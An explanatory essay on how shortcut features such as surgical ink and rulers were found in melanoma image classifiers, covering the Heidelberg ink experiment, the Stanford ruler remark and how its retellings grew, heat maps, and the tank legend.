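# How the ink-marking and ruler shortcuts in melanoma classifiers were discovered

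## Skin photographs, shortcuts and what it means to discover one

Melanoma is a cancer that nearly always starts in the pigment cells of the skin. Doctors look for it by eye and confirm it by biopsy, cutting out some or all of the lesion (the suspect patch of skin) and examining the tissue under a microscope. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, put five-year survival at over 99% for melanomas found in the earliest stages and about 14% for those found in the latest. But an early melanoma can look very much like a nevus (a benign mole; plural nevi), and for decades researchers have tried to get computers to help tell them apart.

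The programs they built are classifiers, trained models that score an image for a diagnosis, here usually melanoma or malignancy. Between about 2017 and 2019, researchers found that some of these models' scores depended on image features with no medical meaning. Clinicians noticed odd scores for moles that had not changed and traced the scores to surgical ink. Developers at Stanford noted that their network was more likely to call a lesion cancerous if the picture contained a ruler. Other classifiers performed well on images with the lesion blacked out.

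Most of the photographs come from dermoscopy, in which a skin lesion is viewed through a lit magnifying instrument that shows structures below the surface. Handheld instruments magnify about ten times, according to *Magnified Dermoscopy in Skin Cancer and Infectious Skin Diseases* (2025). The outermost layer of skin normally reflects too much light to see beneath it, so the clinician removes the glare with gel or oil between skin and lens, or with cross-polarised light. This makes networks of pigment, dots and blood vessels visible. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, cites clinical studies in which doctors caught 70.5% of melanomas with the naked eye and 82.6% when they added dermoscopy. But the images take practice to read. In *Lesion Border Detection in Dermoscopy Images*, Celebi, Schaefer and colleagues (2010) pointed to evidence that dermoscopy can make inexperienced dermatologists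 less accurate, and gave that as a reason for wanting computer analysis.

### How a photograph becomes a score

Until the mid-2010s, most programs for detecting melanoma worked in stages. Mishra and Celebi (2016) describe the usual sequence in *An Overview of Melanoma Detection in Dermoscopy Images Using Image Processing*. The program first outlined the lesion, a step known as segmentation. It then searched for the structures that dermatologists use, such as streaks or a blue-white veil, and measured things like diameter, symmetry, colour and texture. The classifier received only these measurements, which an engineer had chosen in advance.

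A convolutional neural network needs no such list. It takes in the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Esteva and colleagues shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers. The network's first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results, so a filter tuned to edges gives a high number wherever there is an edge. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on. Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and one of Esteva's co-authors, described the progression in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* (2018) as edges first, then simple shapes, then whole objects. The last layer produces a probability for each diagnosis. The Stanford network had 757 disease classes, and its melanoma score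 was the sum of the probabilities for all the types of melanoma among them.

The weights come from training, in which the computer runs a labelled image through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The Stanford group started from a network that Google had trained on about 1.28 million photographs of everyday things, and continued training it on skin images. Instead of programming in what to look for, "you let the algorithm figure it out", Andre Esteva said in Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer* in January 2017. Nothing in this procedure separates the lesion from the rest of the frame. If a purple line on the skin helps reduce the error, training will strengthen the weights that respond to purple lines.

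To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold *t* and call every lesion with a score of at least *t* malignant. Sensitivity is then the share of melanomas called malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions called benign. Lowering *t* catches more melanomas but also raises more false alarms. Varying *t* from 0 to 1 traces a curve of the trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity, and the area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes them in one number. The AUC is also the chance that a random malignant image scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

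This example uses invented scores for three melanomas and four nevi, with a threshold of 0.50. The seven lesions make twelve melanoma-nevus pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the melanoma scores higher. In the right-hand column, every score is 0.20 higher.

| | Original scores | Every score raised by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 0.75, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 |
| Nevi | 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 |
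| Sensitivity | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Specificity | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| AUC | 11 of 12 pairs (92%) | 11 of 12 pairs (92%) |

The false alarms have doubled, but the AUC has not changed because the images are still ranked in the same order. So if ink raised every lesion's score by the same amount, a researcher who reported only the AUC would miss the problem, while a clinic with a fixed threshold would send more healthy people for biopsies.

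In 2017, Esteva and colleagues used the AUC as their headline measure and reported values above 91% on each of three tasks, in a comparison with at least 21 dermatologists. Each dermatologist's decisions to biopsy or reassure gave a single point, made up of one sensitivity and one specificity figure, and most of these points fell below the network's curve.

### Why ink and rulers are in the picture

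An artifact is anything in the photograph that is not skin or lesion, such as ink, a ruler, a gel bubble or a dark corner. Bubbles and dark corners are by-products of the optics. Clinicians add ink and rulers deliberately, usually for a good reason.

Surgeons draw on the skin before cutting out a lesion. In a handout on biopsy technique, the American College of Physicians (2026) tells doctors to plan an excision by outlining it with a surgical pen. Lesions often turn pale after local anaesthetic is injected, so StatPearls, an online medical reference, recommends marking the site beforehand, especially when the lesion is red. A 2025 instalment of *CORESS Feedback*, a series of confidential reports on surgical incidents, describes a surgeon who was running late and operated in the wrong place on a woman with a suspected skin cancer on her shoulder. Somebody had filled in the checklist early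 to save time, recording the site as marked when it was not.

Clinicians photograph the skin at about the same time as they mark it with ink. Patients often cannot remember where a biopsy was, especially once the skin has healed, and *Advantages of Mohs Surgery in the Treatment of NMSC* (2025) describes photographs taken at the time of biopsy as a widely endorsed safeguard against operating on the wrong spot. This description is recent, but ink already appeared in dermoscopic images by 2010, when Celebi and colleagues complained about it.

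Rulers are there because size is a diagnostic sign. Melanomas are usually bigger than benign lesions and start at a diameter of more than 6 mm, as Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, point out. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which runs the large public collection of dermoscopic images known as the ISIC Archive, has even asked for scales. In its consensus statement, Katragadda, Finnane and colleagues (2017), in *Technique Standards for Skin Lesion Imaging*, recommended a scale in every close-up and some way of telling the size in every dermoscopic image, whether a scale built into the lens or a digital one stored with the file. (They also recommended keeping artifacts off the patient's skin, but their example was jewellery.)

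If everyone had followed that advice, harmless and dangerous lesions alike would have had a ruler beside them, and the ruler would have been useless as a clue. But Katragadda and colleagues wrote their statement because no standard was in consistent use, and Novoa told The Daily Beast in 2017 that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them.

However, many of the lesions that worry surgeons enough to ink and remove turn out to be benign. The images that the Stanford group took from the ISIC Archive all showed biopsied lesions, including the nevi, so presumably somebody had been concerned enough about each nevus to cut it. Ink and rulers may plausibly appear more often beside melanomas in a given collection, but one has to count the marked images of each kind to know.

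### From nuisance to clue

Engineers had known about these objects for years. In 2010 Celebi and colleagues wrote that black frames, ink markings, rulers and air bubbles, along with hairs, blood vessels and skin lines, make it harder to find the lesion's border. They were concerned that the border would be less accurate and take longer to compute. Their remedies were to blur the image slightly or to write a special routine for each kind of object. Hair had received the most attention.

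Mishra and Celebi gave a similar list in 2016: hairs, ink, bubbles, ruler marks, date markers and colour calibration charts. They included these among the things that make a lesion hard to outline, along with poor contrast and uneven lighting. Later they advise masking out hair and gel so that the program does not mistake them for clinical features. They advise the same for ruler marks, which resemble hairs but are straighter and shorter. They also recommend removing dark edges and colour wheels before any analysis.

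Neither review treats a ruler as a clue to the diagnosis. Both describe artifacts as things that get in the way of seeing the lesion, and neither mentions that an artifact might help a program guess the label. Someone may still have had the idea by then, but if it had been common knowledge, the reviews would probably have mentioned it.

The omission makes sense given how the older programs worked. Their classifiers received only measurements of the lesion, so a ruler at the edge of the frame could do harm mainly by spoiling the outline. Even that harm was hard to see in the final diagnosis, because, as Celebi and colleagues noted, none of the usual measures of border error captured the effect on the classifier's accuracy. Mishra and Celebi's review lists deep learning as one of several methods for the last stage, after outlining and measuring. Once networks took in the whole photograph, they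 also took in any ruler in it. Esteva and colleagues removed blurred and distant images from their validation and test sets, and kept photographs of the same lesion from being split between training and validation. Their account of preparing the data includes no step for ink or rulers.

In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues warned that dark corners, marker ink, gel bubbles, colour charts, ruler marks and hair could inflate a model's performance through spurious correlations. They added that the field lacked work identifying possible sources of bias in its datasets.

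They were worried about what is now usually called a shortcut, a feature that the classifier uses because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it has no medical bearing on the diagnosis. A ruler that appears equally often beside melanomas and nevi is only an artifact. If it appears mostly beside melanomas, it is a potential shortcut, and it becomes an actual one only if the network's scores depend on it. The lesion's diameter, which the ruler measures, is not a shortcut because it does bear on the diagnosis.

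Ordinary testing is poor at exposing shortcuts. Researchers normally hold back some of their images and test the classifier on those. But if the clinicians who took the test photographs had the same habits as those who took the training photographs, the ruler predicts the label in both sets, and a classifier that relies on it scores higher on the test.

### Suspecting, demonstrating, locating, explaining

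So a good test result will not reveal a shortcut, and someone has to find it another way. Finding a shortcut covers four rather different tasks, and one person does not have to do them all.

Somebody has to suspect the feature, perhaps because of a strange score, knowledge of how a clinic works, or a look through a few hundred training images. Even if the suspicion is correct, it may still be only a guess.

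The most direct way to demonstrate the effect is an intervention test, in which researchers change one thing in an image, such as adding ink, and measure how the score changes. Since the mole is the same in both versions, a difference in its appearance cannot explain the result. Comparing inked lesions with clean ones gives much weaker evidence, because the inked ones may look more dangerous anyway. A hidden-lesion test is broader. Researchers train and test a classifier on images in which the lesion is blacked out, and a good score shows that something outside the blacked-out area predicts the label, without identifying what it is.

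Locating the feature means finding which part of the image the score depends on. Researchers usually do this with a heat map (or saliency map), a picture marking the pixels that an attribution method rates as most important to the classifier's output. One simple method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A bright patch over a ruler shows the researcher where to look, but it does not measure how far the score would fall without the ruler. Heat maps are one kind of interpretability tool, a method for explaining what a trained model responds to. Other tools test whether a human-named concept, such as "ruler", influences the output, or generate an altered copy of the image that would receive a different score.

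The obvious explanation for why the network learned to use ink is that more of the melanomas than of the nevi in the training set had ink beside them. Researchers can check this by counting the marked images in each class. A stricter check would be to retrain the network on images without that imbalance and see whether the effect disappears. The explanation is so plausible that researchers may be tempted to skip both checks.

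These steps can happen in a different order. A heat map could raise the first suspicion, or an experiment could turn up an effect that nobody expected. People can therefore disagree about who or what deserves credit for the ink and ruler findings. The credit could go to observers who knew the clinic or the photographs and noticed that something was off. It could also go to the experiments on the images, since before them there was only a hunch. Some would credit interpretability, because its tools made visible what the classifiers were responding to. The strong form of this last claim requires a case where a tool highlighted the ink or the ruler before anyone had thought of it.

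## The ink markings: clinicians noticed odd scores on unchanged moles

The evidence that observers discovered a shortcut is strongest for the ink, and it comes from a dermatology clinic. In 2018 a group led from Heidelberg University tested Moleanalyzer pro, a program that the German company FotoFinder sells to dermatologists. It was already approved as a medical device for the European market. Its convolutional neural network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, and it scores each lesion from 0 to 1, with higher scores for lesions that look more like melanoma. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) reported in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* that drawing on the skin beside harmless moles with a surgical pen made the program call many more of the moles malignant.

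The paper gives two accounts of where the idea came from. In the introduction, the authors start from what was already common knowledge. Artifacts can upset the computer analysis of skin images, and doctors routinely mark suspicious lesions with gentian violet, the purple dye in surgical pens, so the dye's effect should be tested. In the discussion, the authors say they had seen the classification of moles under follow-up change to "malignant" when ink was visible, though the moles were nearly unchanged from one picture to the next.

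Both accounts can be true. Researchers tend to present a study in a medical paper as the next logical step, whatever prompted it, so the discussion is probably closer to what happened, though it is a short recollection rather than a set of documented cases. The group collected its data between August and November 2018 and published the following August, so it was presumably recalling events from at least several months earlier. On either account, people familiar with skin clinic practice raised the suspicion, and heat maps came only afterwards.

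### The same mole at two visits

Dermatologists photograph the moles of high-risk patients repeatedly, because a melanoma tends to change and a nevus mostly stays the same. FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro Original user manual* (2024) describes a screen that helps them compare two photographs side by side. It lists the lesion's area, perimeter, diameter and aspect ratio in each photograph, the percentage change in these measurements, and the malignancy score. The manual covers a later version than the Heidelberg group tested, but it gives an idea of how someone might notice that the score had risen sharply when the measurements had not changed.

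A follow-up series is a kind of natural experiment. Photographs of two different patients differ in both the lesion and the rest of the image, so either could explain a difference in score. But an unchanged mole looks roughly the same in each photograph, so a large difference in score has to come mainly from the rest of the image. If the latest photograph includes a purple line that was absent from the previous one, the line is an obvious possible cause.

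A developer who has only one photograph of each lesion cannot make this comparison. An inked nevus with a high score looks like any other false alarm, and false alarms are common. Even without ink, Moleanalyzer pro misclassified 17 of the 107 nevi in the Heidelberg study. An eighteenth error would not stand out unless the developer had an unmarked photograph of the same mole and a reason to look at it.

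But follow-up photographs are also an imperfect control. A "nearly unchanged" mole may still have changed slightly, and a doctor may have marked it because it had started to look suspicious. Camera position and lighting can differ between visits too.

Scores also change without any ink. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*, a 2026 poster from the same Heidelberg department, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues ran Moleanalyzer pro on 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions, varying the zoom and rotation or retaking the picture. The classification changed for 7.5% of images, and the score moved by 0.10 on average. A clinic that follows hundreds of moles should therefore expect a small but steady number of changed classifications, and a few of these will coincide with ink by chance. The clinicians' observations were a good reason to run an experiment,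 but they could not show on their own that ink was responsible.

### 130 lesions, with and without ink

Winkler and colleagues prepared unmarked, marked and cropped images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They photographed each nevus on the patient's skin, drew beside it with a gentian violet pen, and photographed it again. For the melanomas, they added the ink digitally to existing photographs, though the abstract describes all the lesions as photographed with and without the pen. To make the cropped images, they cut each picture by hand around the lesion so that the ink fell outside the frame.

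A neural network may respond differently to digital ink than to real ink, so the researchers compared the program's scores for both kinds of marking on 20 nevi and found them similar. With only 20 nevi, the check could have missed a modest difference. This limitation mainly affects conclusions about melanomas, since the main finding concerns nevi with real ink on living skin.

The abstract reports percentages. The table turns them back into lesions.

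| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevi called benign (specificity) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) |
| Nevi called malignant | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Melanomas called malignant (sensitivity) | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| Mean score of the nevi | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 96.9% | 92.2% | 99.3% |

The classifier labelled 41 more nevi as malignant when there was ink beside them, more than tripling the false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart, at 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it. The mean score also rose from the lowest category to the highest under the bands in FotoFinder's 2024 manual, which counts scores up to 0.2 as inconspicuous and scores of 0.50 or more as conspicuous.

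Figures from Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that taking a second photograph would not have caused this by itself. With ink, the verdict changed from benign to malignant for at least 38% of the nevi. When the Heidelberg doctors only repeated or varied the photograph, 7.5% of verdicts changed in either direction. The mean score rose by 0.38 with ink, nearly four times the typical variation between photographs. The comparison is rough because the poster includes malignant lesions and probably describes a later version of the program, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

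The program already recognised 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink, so ink could add only one, and it did. Sensitivity rose only because the program called more lesions malignant overall. It called 39 lesions malignant without ink, 22 of them correctly, and 81 with ink, 23 of them correctly. A doctor who trusted it would have removed 41 more harmless moles to catch one more melanoma.

The AUC fell by less than five percentage points, a small drop compared with the collapse in specificity. Of the 2,461 possible melanoma-nevus pairs, the program ranked about 76 in the wrong order without ink and about 192 with it. In most pairs, the inked melanoma still scored higher than the inked nevus, even though both now tended to be above the threshold. Because the AUC fell, the ink cannot have raised every score by the same amount.

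A study in which every nevus carries ink also exaggerates the effect on a clinic's overall figures. If a clinic examined 1,000 nevi and had marked 100 of them, the program would raise about 197 false alarms at the rates in the table, compared with 159 if none were marked, and specificity would fall from 84% to 80%. The clinic could easily mistake a drop of that size for ordinary variation between patients. The clinical observation was therefore also valuable because someone watching individual moles could notice a problem that would barely change the clinic's totals.

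Cropping produced the best results, with only 3 false alarms. If it had only undone the effect of the ink, the number should have returned to about 17. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and anything else near the edge of the picture, and it makes the lesion fill more of the frame, so one or more of these changes must have helped too. The cropped images are therefore poor evidence about ink in particular, and the evidence for its effect comes from comparing marked and unmarked skin.

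Cropping is not an easy remedy either. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, cite the Heidelberg group's warning that an experienced dermatologist has to do it, because a careless crop can remove important information. They add that this takes time and money. Winkler and colleagues recommended a simpler approach: keeping ink out of any picture meant for a neural network.

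### What the heat maps added

After deciding to test ink, Winkler and colleagues made heat maps with a method they call vanilla gradient descent backpropagation. It computes the derivative ∂*s*/∂*xᵢ*, which measures how the score *s* responds to a slight change in each pixel *xᵢ*. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the weights. Pixels with large derivatives appear bright on the map.

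The maps linked the markings to the false alarms. For some nevi they highlighted the ink, as expected if the program was responding to it. For others the ink apparently did not affect the program. This variation fits the counts, since the program still classified 49 of the 107 nevi as benign with ink beside them. It also fits the fall in AUC, which could only happen if the ink affected some lesions more than others.

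The maps probably contributed little, since the researchers had added the ink themselves and had deliberately changed nothing else between the two photographs. They measured the size of the effect by counting verdicts, not from the maps.

Ink might have raised the scores indirectly. For instance, a strong purple line could shift a camera's automatic colour balance and so make the mole itself look different. If that were the whole explanation, the maps should be bright over the mole and dark over the ink. The ink was bright, which makes a direct response to it more likely. The check on 20 nevi, an intervention test, also points to a direct response. Digital ink leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, and the scores were still comparable to those for real ink.

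Here the suspicion came first, then the experiment, with the heat maps as supporting evidence. Someone could instead have started by making heat maps of a few dozen follow-up images and asking why the margins were highlighted. The Heidelberg group did not, so its paper is weak support for the claim that interpretability discovered the ink problem.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment showed convincingly that ink raised the scores of nevi in one commercial program in 2018, though it tested only one kind of dye and 130 lesions. It did not establish why the program responded to ink. Winkler and colleagues wrote that a predominance of markings among the melanomas in the training images "may have induced" the association. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that the model and its training images are proprietary, so outsiders cannot count the inked melanomas and nevi. Winkler and colleagues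 counted ink in the public ISIC Archive, which is at best a stand-in for the company's collection.

It is also unclear how many patients the fault would have harmed. A surgeon often draws on a mole after deciding to remove it, and a false alarm at that point does not affect that decision. The danger is greater when somebody runs the program on an inked mole to decide whether to remove it, or later runs it on old photographs that contain ink. The experiment measured how the program responds to ink but did not measure how often doctors give it inked pictures.

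Some of the authors had ties to the industry. Holger Haenssle, the senior author, disclosed honoraria or travel expenses from several companies that develop devices for skin cancer screening, including FotoFinder. The paper reported a serious fault in a FotoFinder product, so any bias in the company's favour would have worked against the main result. The connection may have helped the research, because gradient heat maps require access to the network's internals, which customers would not normally have.

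### Later tests of the ink effect

Haenssle's team later shared the image pairs with other researchers. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used them in 2021 to test a different network, EfficientNet-B3, which they trained on public ISIC images. They could not reproduce the bias in FotoFinder's training data, so they created one. They removed the benign lesions with ink from the training set and added randomly altered copies of the malignant lesions with ink, until ink strongly predicted melanoma. They then trained the network six times from different random starting points. Its AUC on the Heidelberg lesions averaged 99.0% without ink and 90.2% with it.

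This confirms that the image pairs can reveal an ink shortcut in a quite different network, and that a sufficiently imbalanced training set will produce one. It is not independent evidence that ordinary training produces the shortcut, because the researchers chose the degree of imbalance to get an effect like the one in the 2019 paper. They also reported only AUC for this test, so we can't tell how many nevi crossed a given threshold.

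Their real aim was to stop the network from relying on the ink. In the method that worked best for ink, they added a second output and trained it to detect markings from the network's internal features. They trained the rest of the network to make that detection fail while still recognising melanomas. This raised the AUC on inked images to 95.7%. Two other methods reached 94.9% and 91.7%, but none of the three matched the AUC on clean images.

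All three methods require every training image to be labelled as with or without ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used a computer to find images with possible ink by colour, then checked them by eye. A developer can label images this way only after somebody has suspected ink, so the methods could correct the fault the Heidelberg clinicians noticed but would not have revealed it.

Ink also appears in test photographs for newer systems that combine images with text. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model in Classification of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Mijares, Jairath and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 68 lesions that doctors at Indiana University clinics had biopsied. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and DermFlow, a dermatology system built on Claude that also received the patients' histories. The photographs of 39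 lesions included a clinical marker such as surgical pen. Diagnostic accuracy was higher when a marker was present, and the AI systems seemed to benefit more than the clinicians.

That is what one would expect from a model that treats ink as a warning sign. Doctors usually mark lesions that worry them, so a model that responds to ink is partly picking up the doctor's opinion. But the evidence is weak. The researchers say they would need a larger sample to detect significant differences. Only 4 of the 68 lesions were benign, so a model that leaned towards suspicion for any reason would usually have been right. Nobody photographed the same lesion with and without ink, so the marked lesions may have been easier to diagnose. Taking both photographs, as in the Heidelberg study, would be a simple way to settle the question for these models.

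FotoFinder has released newer versions of Moleanalyzer pro. The full 2024 manual covers version 6.1, and *Moleanalyzer pro Kort brukermanual* (2024), a short guide in Norwegian, covers version 6.2. In the full manual, FotoFinder tells doctors not to use the AI score if there are contaminations or markings within 30 mm of the lesion. That is a large distance, given that the manual also excludes lesions more than 20 mm across. The example given is tattoos, but the rule seems to cover surgical ink too, so a doctor who followed it strictly could hardly ever use the score on a mole that a surgeon had already outlined.

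An instruction to users does not show whether the network still responds to ink. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test ink in their 2026 poster, which varied zoom, rotation and repetition. They measured a specificity of 87.8% on their baseline images, close to the 84.1% for unmarked skin in the 2019 paper, but a program could score that well on unmarked skin even if ink still misled it. The 45.8% figure therefore applies to the program as it was in 2018.

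FotoFinder has also built a heat map into *Moleanalyzer pro*. According to the manual, red areas mattered most to the score and blue areas least, and the map can help a doctor see whether "interfering factors" affected the result. On its product page, FotoFinder also presents the map as a way to check for the influence of artifacts, although only customers with the online version get it. The clinicians in Heidelberg became suspicious because they could compare a mole with its own earlier photograph, but if the heat map is accurate, a doctor using it might become suspicious at a patient's first visit.

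## The rulers: a brief remark by the Stanford developers and its retellings

There is much less evidence for the ruler story than for the ink story. The only first-hand sources are a remark one of the Stanford developers made to a reporter in 2017 and a few sentences he and four colleagues published the following year. Later writers have added details that appear in neither source, including the claim that a heat map exposed the problem.

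### The 2017 paper and its heat maps

The network is presumably the one that Esteva and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2017. They do not mention rulers in the paper, its methods section or its extended data. They discuss differences in zoom, angle and lighting, and expected the large number of images to make the network robust to them. That is reasonable for differences unrelated to the diagnosis, which tend to average out. But if dermatologists mostly measure the lesions that worry them, more photographs only give the network more examples of rulers beside worrying lesions.

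Only 3,374 of the 129,450 images, fewer than 3%, were dermoscopic. The rest were ordinary photographs from online collections and Stanford's hospital. A ruler in an ordinary photograph is usually a separate object someone has put next to the lesion, whereas the scale in a dermoscopic image is often part of the instrument.

One step in the training may have accidentally weakened the ruler's influence. To get more training images from each photograph, the group made many copies, rotating each to a random angle and cropping it to the largest upright rectangle that fitted inside. A square photograph rotated by 45 degrees loses half its area this way, all from its outer parts. This would have removed rulers from some copies, though a ruler close to the lesion would usually have remained.

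Esteva and colleagues also made heat maps, using the same sort of pixel derivatives as the Heidelberg group did later. They took the derivatives of the network's error, not of its score, and added up their sizes for red, green and blue:

*m* = |∂*L*/∂*R*| + |∂*L*/∂*G*| + |∂*L*/∂*B*|

Here *L* is the error and *m* is the pixel's importance. They published maps for nine photographs, one for each of nine broad groups of skin disease, and concluded that the network concentrated on the lesions and ignored the background and healthy skin.

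If this was the same network that favoured rulers, the conclusion was too optimistic. But the maps covered only nine photographs, and a map can highlight a ruler only if there is one in the picture. The maps illustrated how the network worked on typical cases and were not a search for faults. Still, the Stanford group described no other use of heat maps in the paper, and these maps gave the developers no reason to worry about rulers.

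### What the developers reported afterwards

Roberto Novoa, who had helped start the project, raised the subject with The Daily Beast later in 2017. He said that algorithms, like people, can learn biases. According to the article, the algorithm was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. The ruler claim is the reporter's paraphrase, so little can be inferred from its exact wording. The article quotes Novoa only on the dermatologists' measuring habits.

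The developers gave their own account in October 2018 in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a response to two letters in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology* about the promise and pitfalls of such programs. Three of the five authors, Brett Kuprel, Novoa and Justin Ko, had also worked on the *Nature* paper. Narla and colleagues warned that an algorithm may base its decisions on features of unstandardised photographs. In their own work, they had noted that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and they explained that images with rulers were more often malignant in their dataset.

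The developers gave no count of the rulers and no estimate of how much a ruler raised the score. They also did not say who had noticed the pattern or how. The word "noted" could mean that someone saw a lot of rulers while looking through the false alarms, compared scores for images with and without rulers, or made more heat maps.

The observation also does not show that the classifier used the rulers. Suppose a collection has 100 images with rulers, of which 60 show malignant lesions, and 100 without, of which 20 do. A perfect classifier would call 60 of the first group and 20 of the second malignant, so it would be three times as likely to call an image with a ruler malignant even if the ruler had no effect on its output. Narla and colleagues explain their observation by saying that images with rulers were more often malignant, but that would produce the same pattern in a classifier with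 no shortcut.

Comparing the false alarms for benign lesions with and without rulers would give better evidence, and an intervention test would settle the matter. The developers may well have done one of these. They had access to the network and knew the images, and people do not usually invent flaws in their own work. But they published no such comparison or test, and the training images are not public, so outsiders cannot count the rulers in them.

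It is also unclear which images they meant. The Daily Beast refers to a set of biopsy images, while Narla and colleagues refer only to their dataset. Esteva and colleagues had biopsy results for all 1,942 test images but not for all the training images. If rulers also appeared mostly beside malignant lesions in the test images, the shortcut would have inflated the published results. If the imbalance existed only in the training images, it would probably have made the test results slightly worse.

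Other accounts from the group do not supply the missing information. Neither the 2017 Stanford News announcement of the work nor the project's web page, Stanford University's *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer*, mentions rulers. The abstract of Kuprel's doctoral thesis, *Two medical applications of deep neural networks* (2021), covers the skin network but does not mention the problem. Novoa's profile at Stanford Medicine lists bias and interpretability as separate difficulties of deep learning.

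Novoa is the only person known to be involved in both accounts of the ruler. As a dermatologist, he knew when his colleagues use rulers, which probably helped the team understand the pattern, but this does not show that he noticed it first.

The 2018 commentary is also relevant to who first worried about ink. Narla and colleagues listed both pen markings and rulers among the things that vary between photographs, ten months before the Heidelberg group published its ink study. But they did not report any observations about ink, and the Heidelberg group was already collecting its data when the commentary appeared.

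### How the heat map entered the story

The early retellings stayed fairly close to what Novoa had told the reporter. A commentary excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Long-promised AI revolution’ in healthcare delayed by shortcomings* (2019) used dermatologists' rulers to illustrate how deep learning can give too much weight to accidental associations. The example was about clinical habits and did not rely on a heat map.

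A very different version was circulating by August 2023, when Alex (2023) quoted it in *AI and the ruler* on the blog Weird Universe. In this version, a model seemed to have matched dermatologists until a closer look at its "saliency methods" revealed that a ruler was the "single most influential thing" it looked for. Alex traced the story to the 2018 commentary and printed the original passage below the retelling. Somebody had added both details, since Narla and colleagues did not mention saliency or rank the ruler against any other feature.

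The origin of this version is uncertain. It may have come from *When AI flags the ruler, not the tumor* (2021), an item in a series called VB Live, whose full title also mentions other arguments for "abolishing the black box". It would have helped that case if a tool for looking inside the network had caught the error. But this is a guess based mostly on the title and the date.

A heat map would not normally be enough to support the stronger claim, because it rates the pixels in a single image. To show that rulers mattered more than anything else, the developers would have to make maps for many images, mark the rulers, and compare their ratings with those of the lesions. Even then, the result would apply only to images with rulers. The developers may have done some of this without publishing it, but the retelling is not evidence that they did.

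According to a physician's blog post, *Ruler* (2024), the research team instead noticed something odd about the results and found that they had accidentally trained a "ruler detector", which reported cancer whenever an image contained a ruler. This account fits the word "noted" better than the saliency version does, but it too adds to the developers' remark, by including the odd results and the word "whenever".

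The *Nature* results show that the network did more than detect rulers. In one test, Esteva and colleagues had it sort images into nine groups of disease and averaged its accuracy over the groups. A program that responded only to rulers could give just two answers, one for images with a ruler and one for images without, so at best it would get two of the nine groups entirely right, for an average of 22%. The Stanford network averaged 55.4%, about the same as the two dermatologists who tried the task. It must have learned a good deal about skin, although a ruler could still have had a large effect on whether it called a particular lesion malignant.

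The two retellings contradict each other about who deserves credit for the ruler finding, and neither can be used to settle the question. Based on the published record, the developers made the observation, but how they did so is unknown.

### The tank legend

In an older AI story of this kind, researchers train a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It does very well, but then somebody realises that all the pictures with tanks were taken in one sort of weather and all those without in another, so the network has only learned to recognise cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, concludes that this probably never happened.

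The story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had ever confirmed this. According to the essay, the research was probably that of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Their group was already considering ways to remove differences in overall brightness, so its system may not have been able to make this mistake. The Army then classified the final reports, so the researchers had little chance to correct any rumours.

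By the early 1990s the question had become an anecdote with a punchline. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called it a "legend" in a 1992 article but told it without that word in a book the same year. Other versions disagree on most details, including whose tanks they were, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud, and how the problem was discovered. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently.

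The tank story resembles the ruler story, and one of the essay's readers, who recalled a version of the tank story from a 1990 course, made the same comparison. In both cases, people have retold a short remark because it makes a useful point, and have added an account of how the error was discovered, which the original remark lacked.

But the ruler story has a much better source than the tank story. Fredkin was an audience member speculating about someone else's network, while Narla and colleagues were describing their own in a journal, less than two years after the *Nature* paper. Retellings of the tank story turned a possible error into an actual one. The developers in the ruler story did report an error, if a little tentatively, and later writers added claims about how it was discovered and how large the effect was.

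Another example in the essay is closer to the saliency version. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the bad classifier behind a popular story about a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people would spot the fault when given an explanation of the classifier's decisions. The following year, a writer presented the fault as an accident, and readers could easily have concluded that the network's designers had been fooled.

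### Scale bars in a commercial classifier

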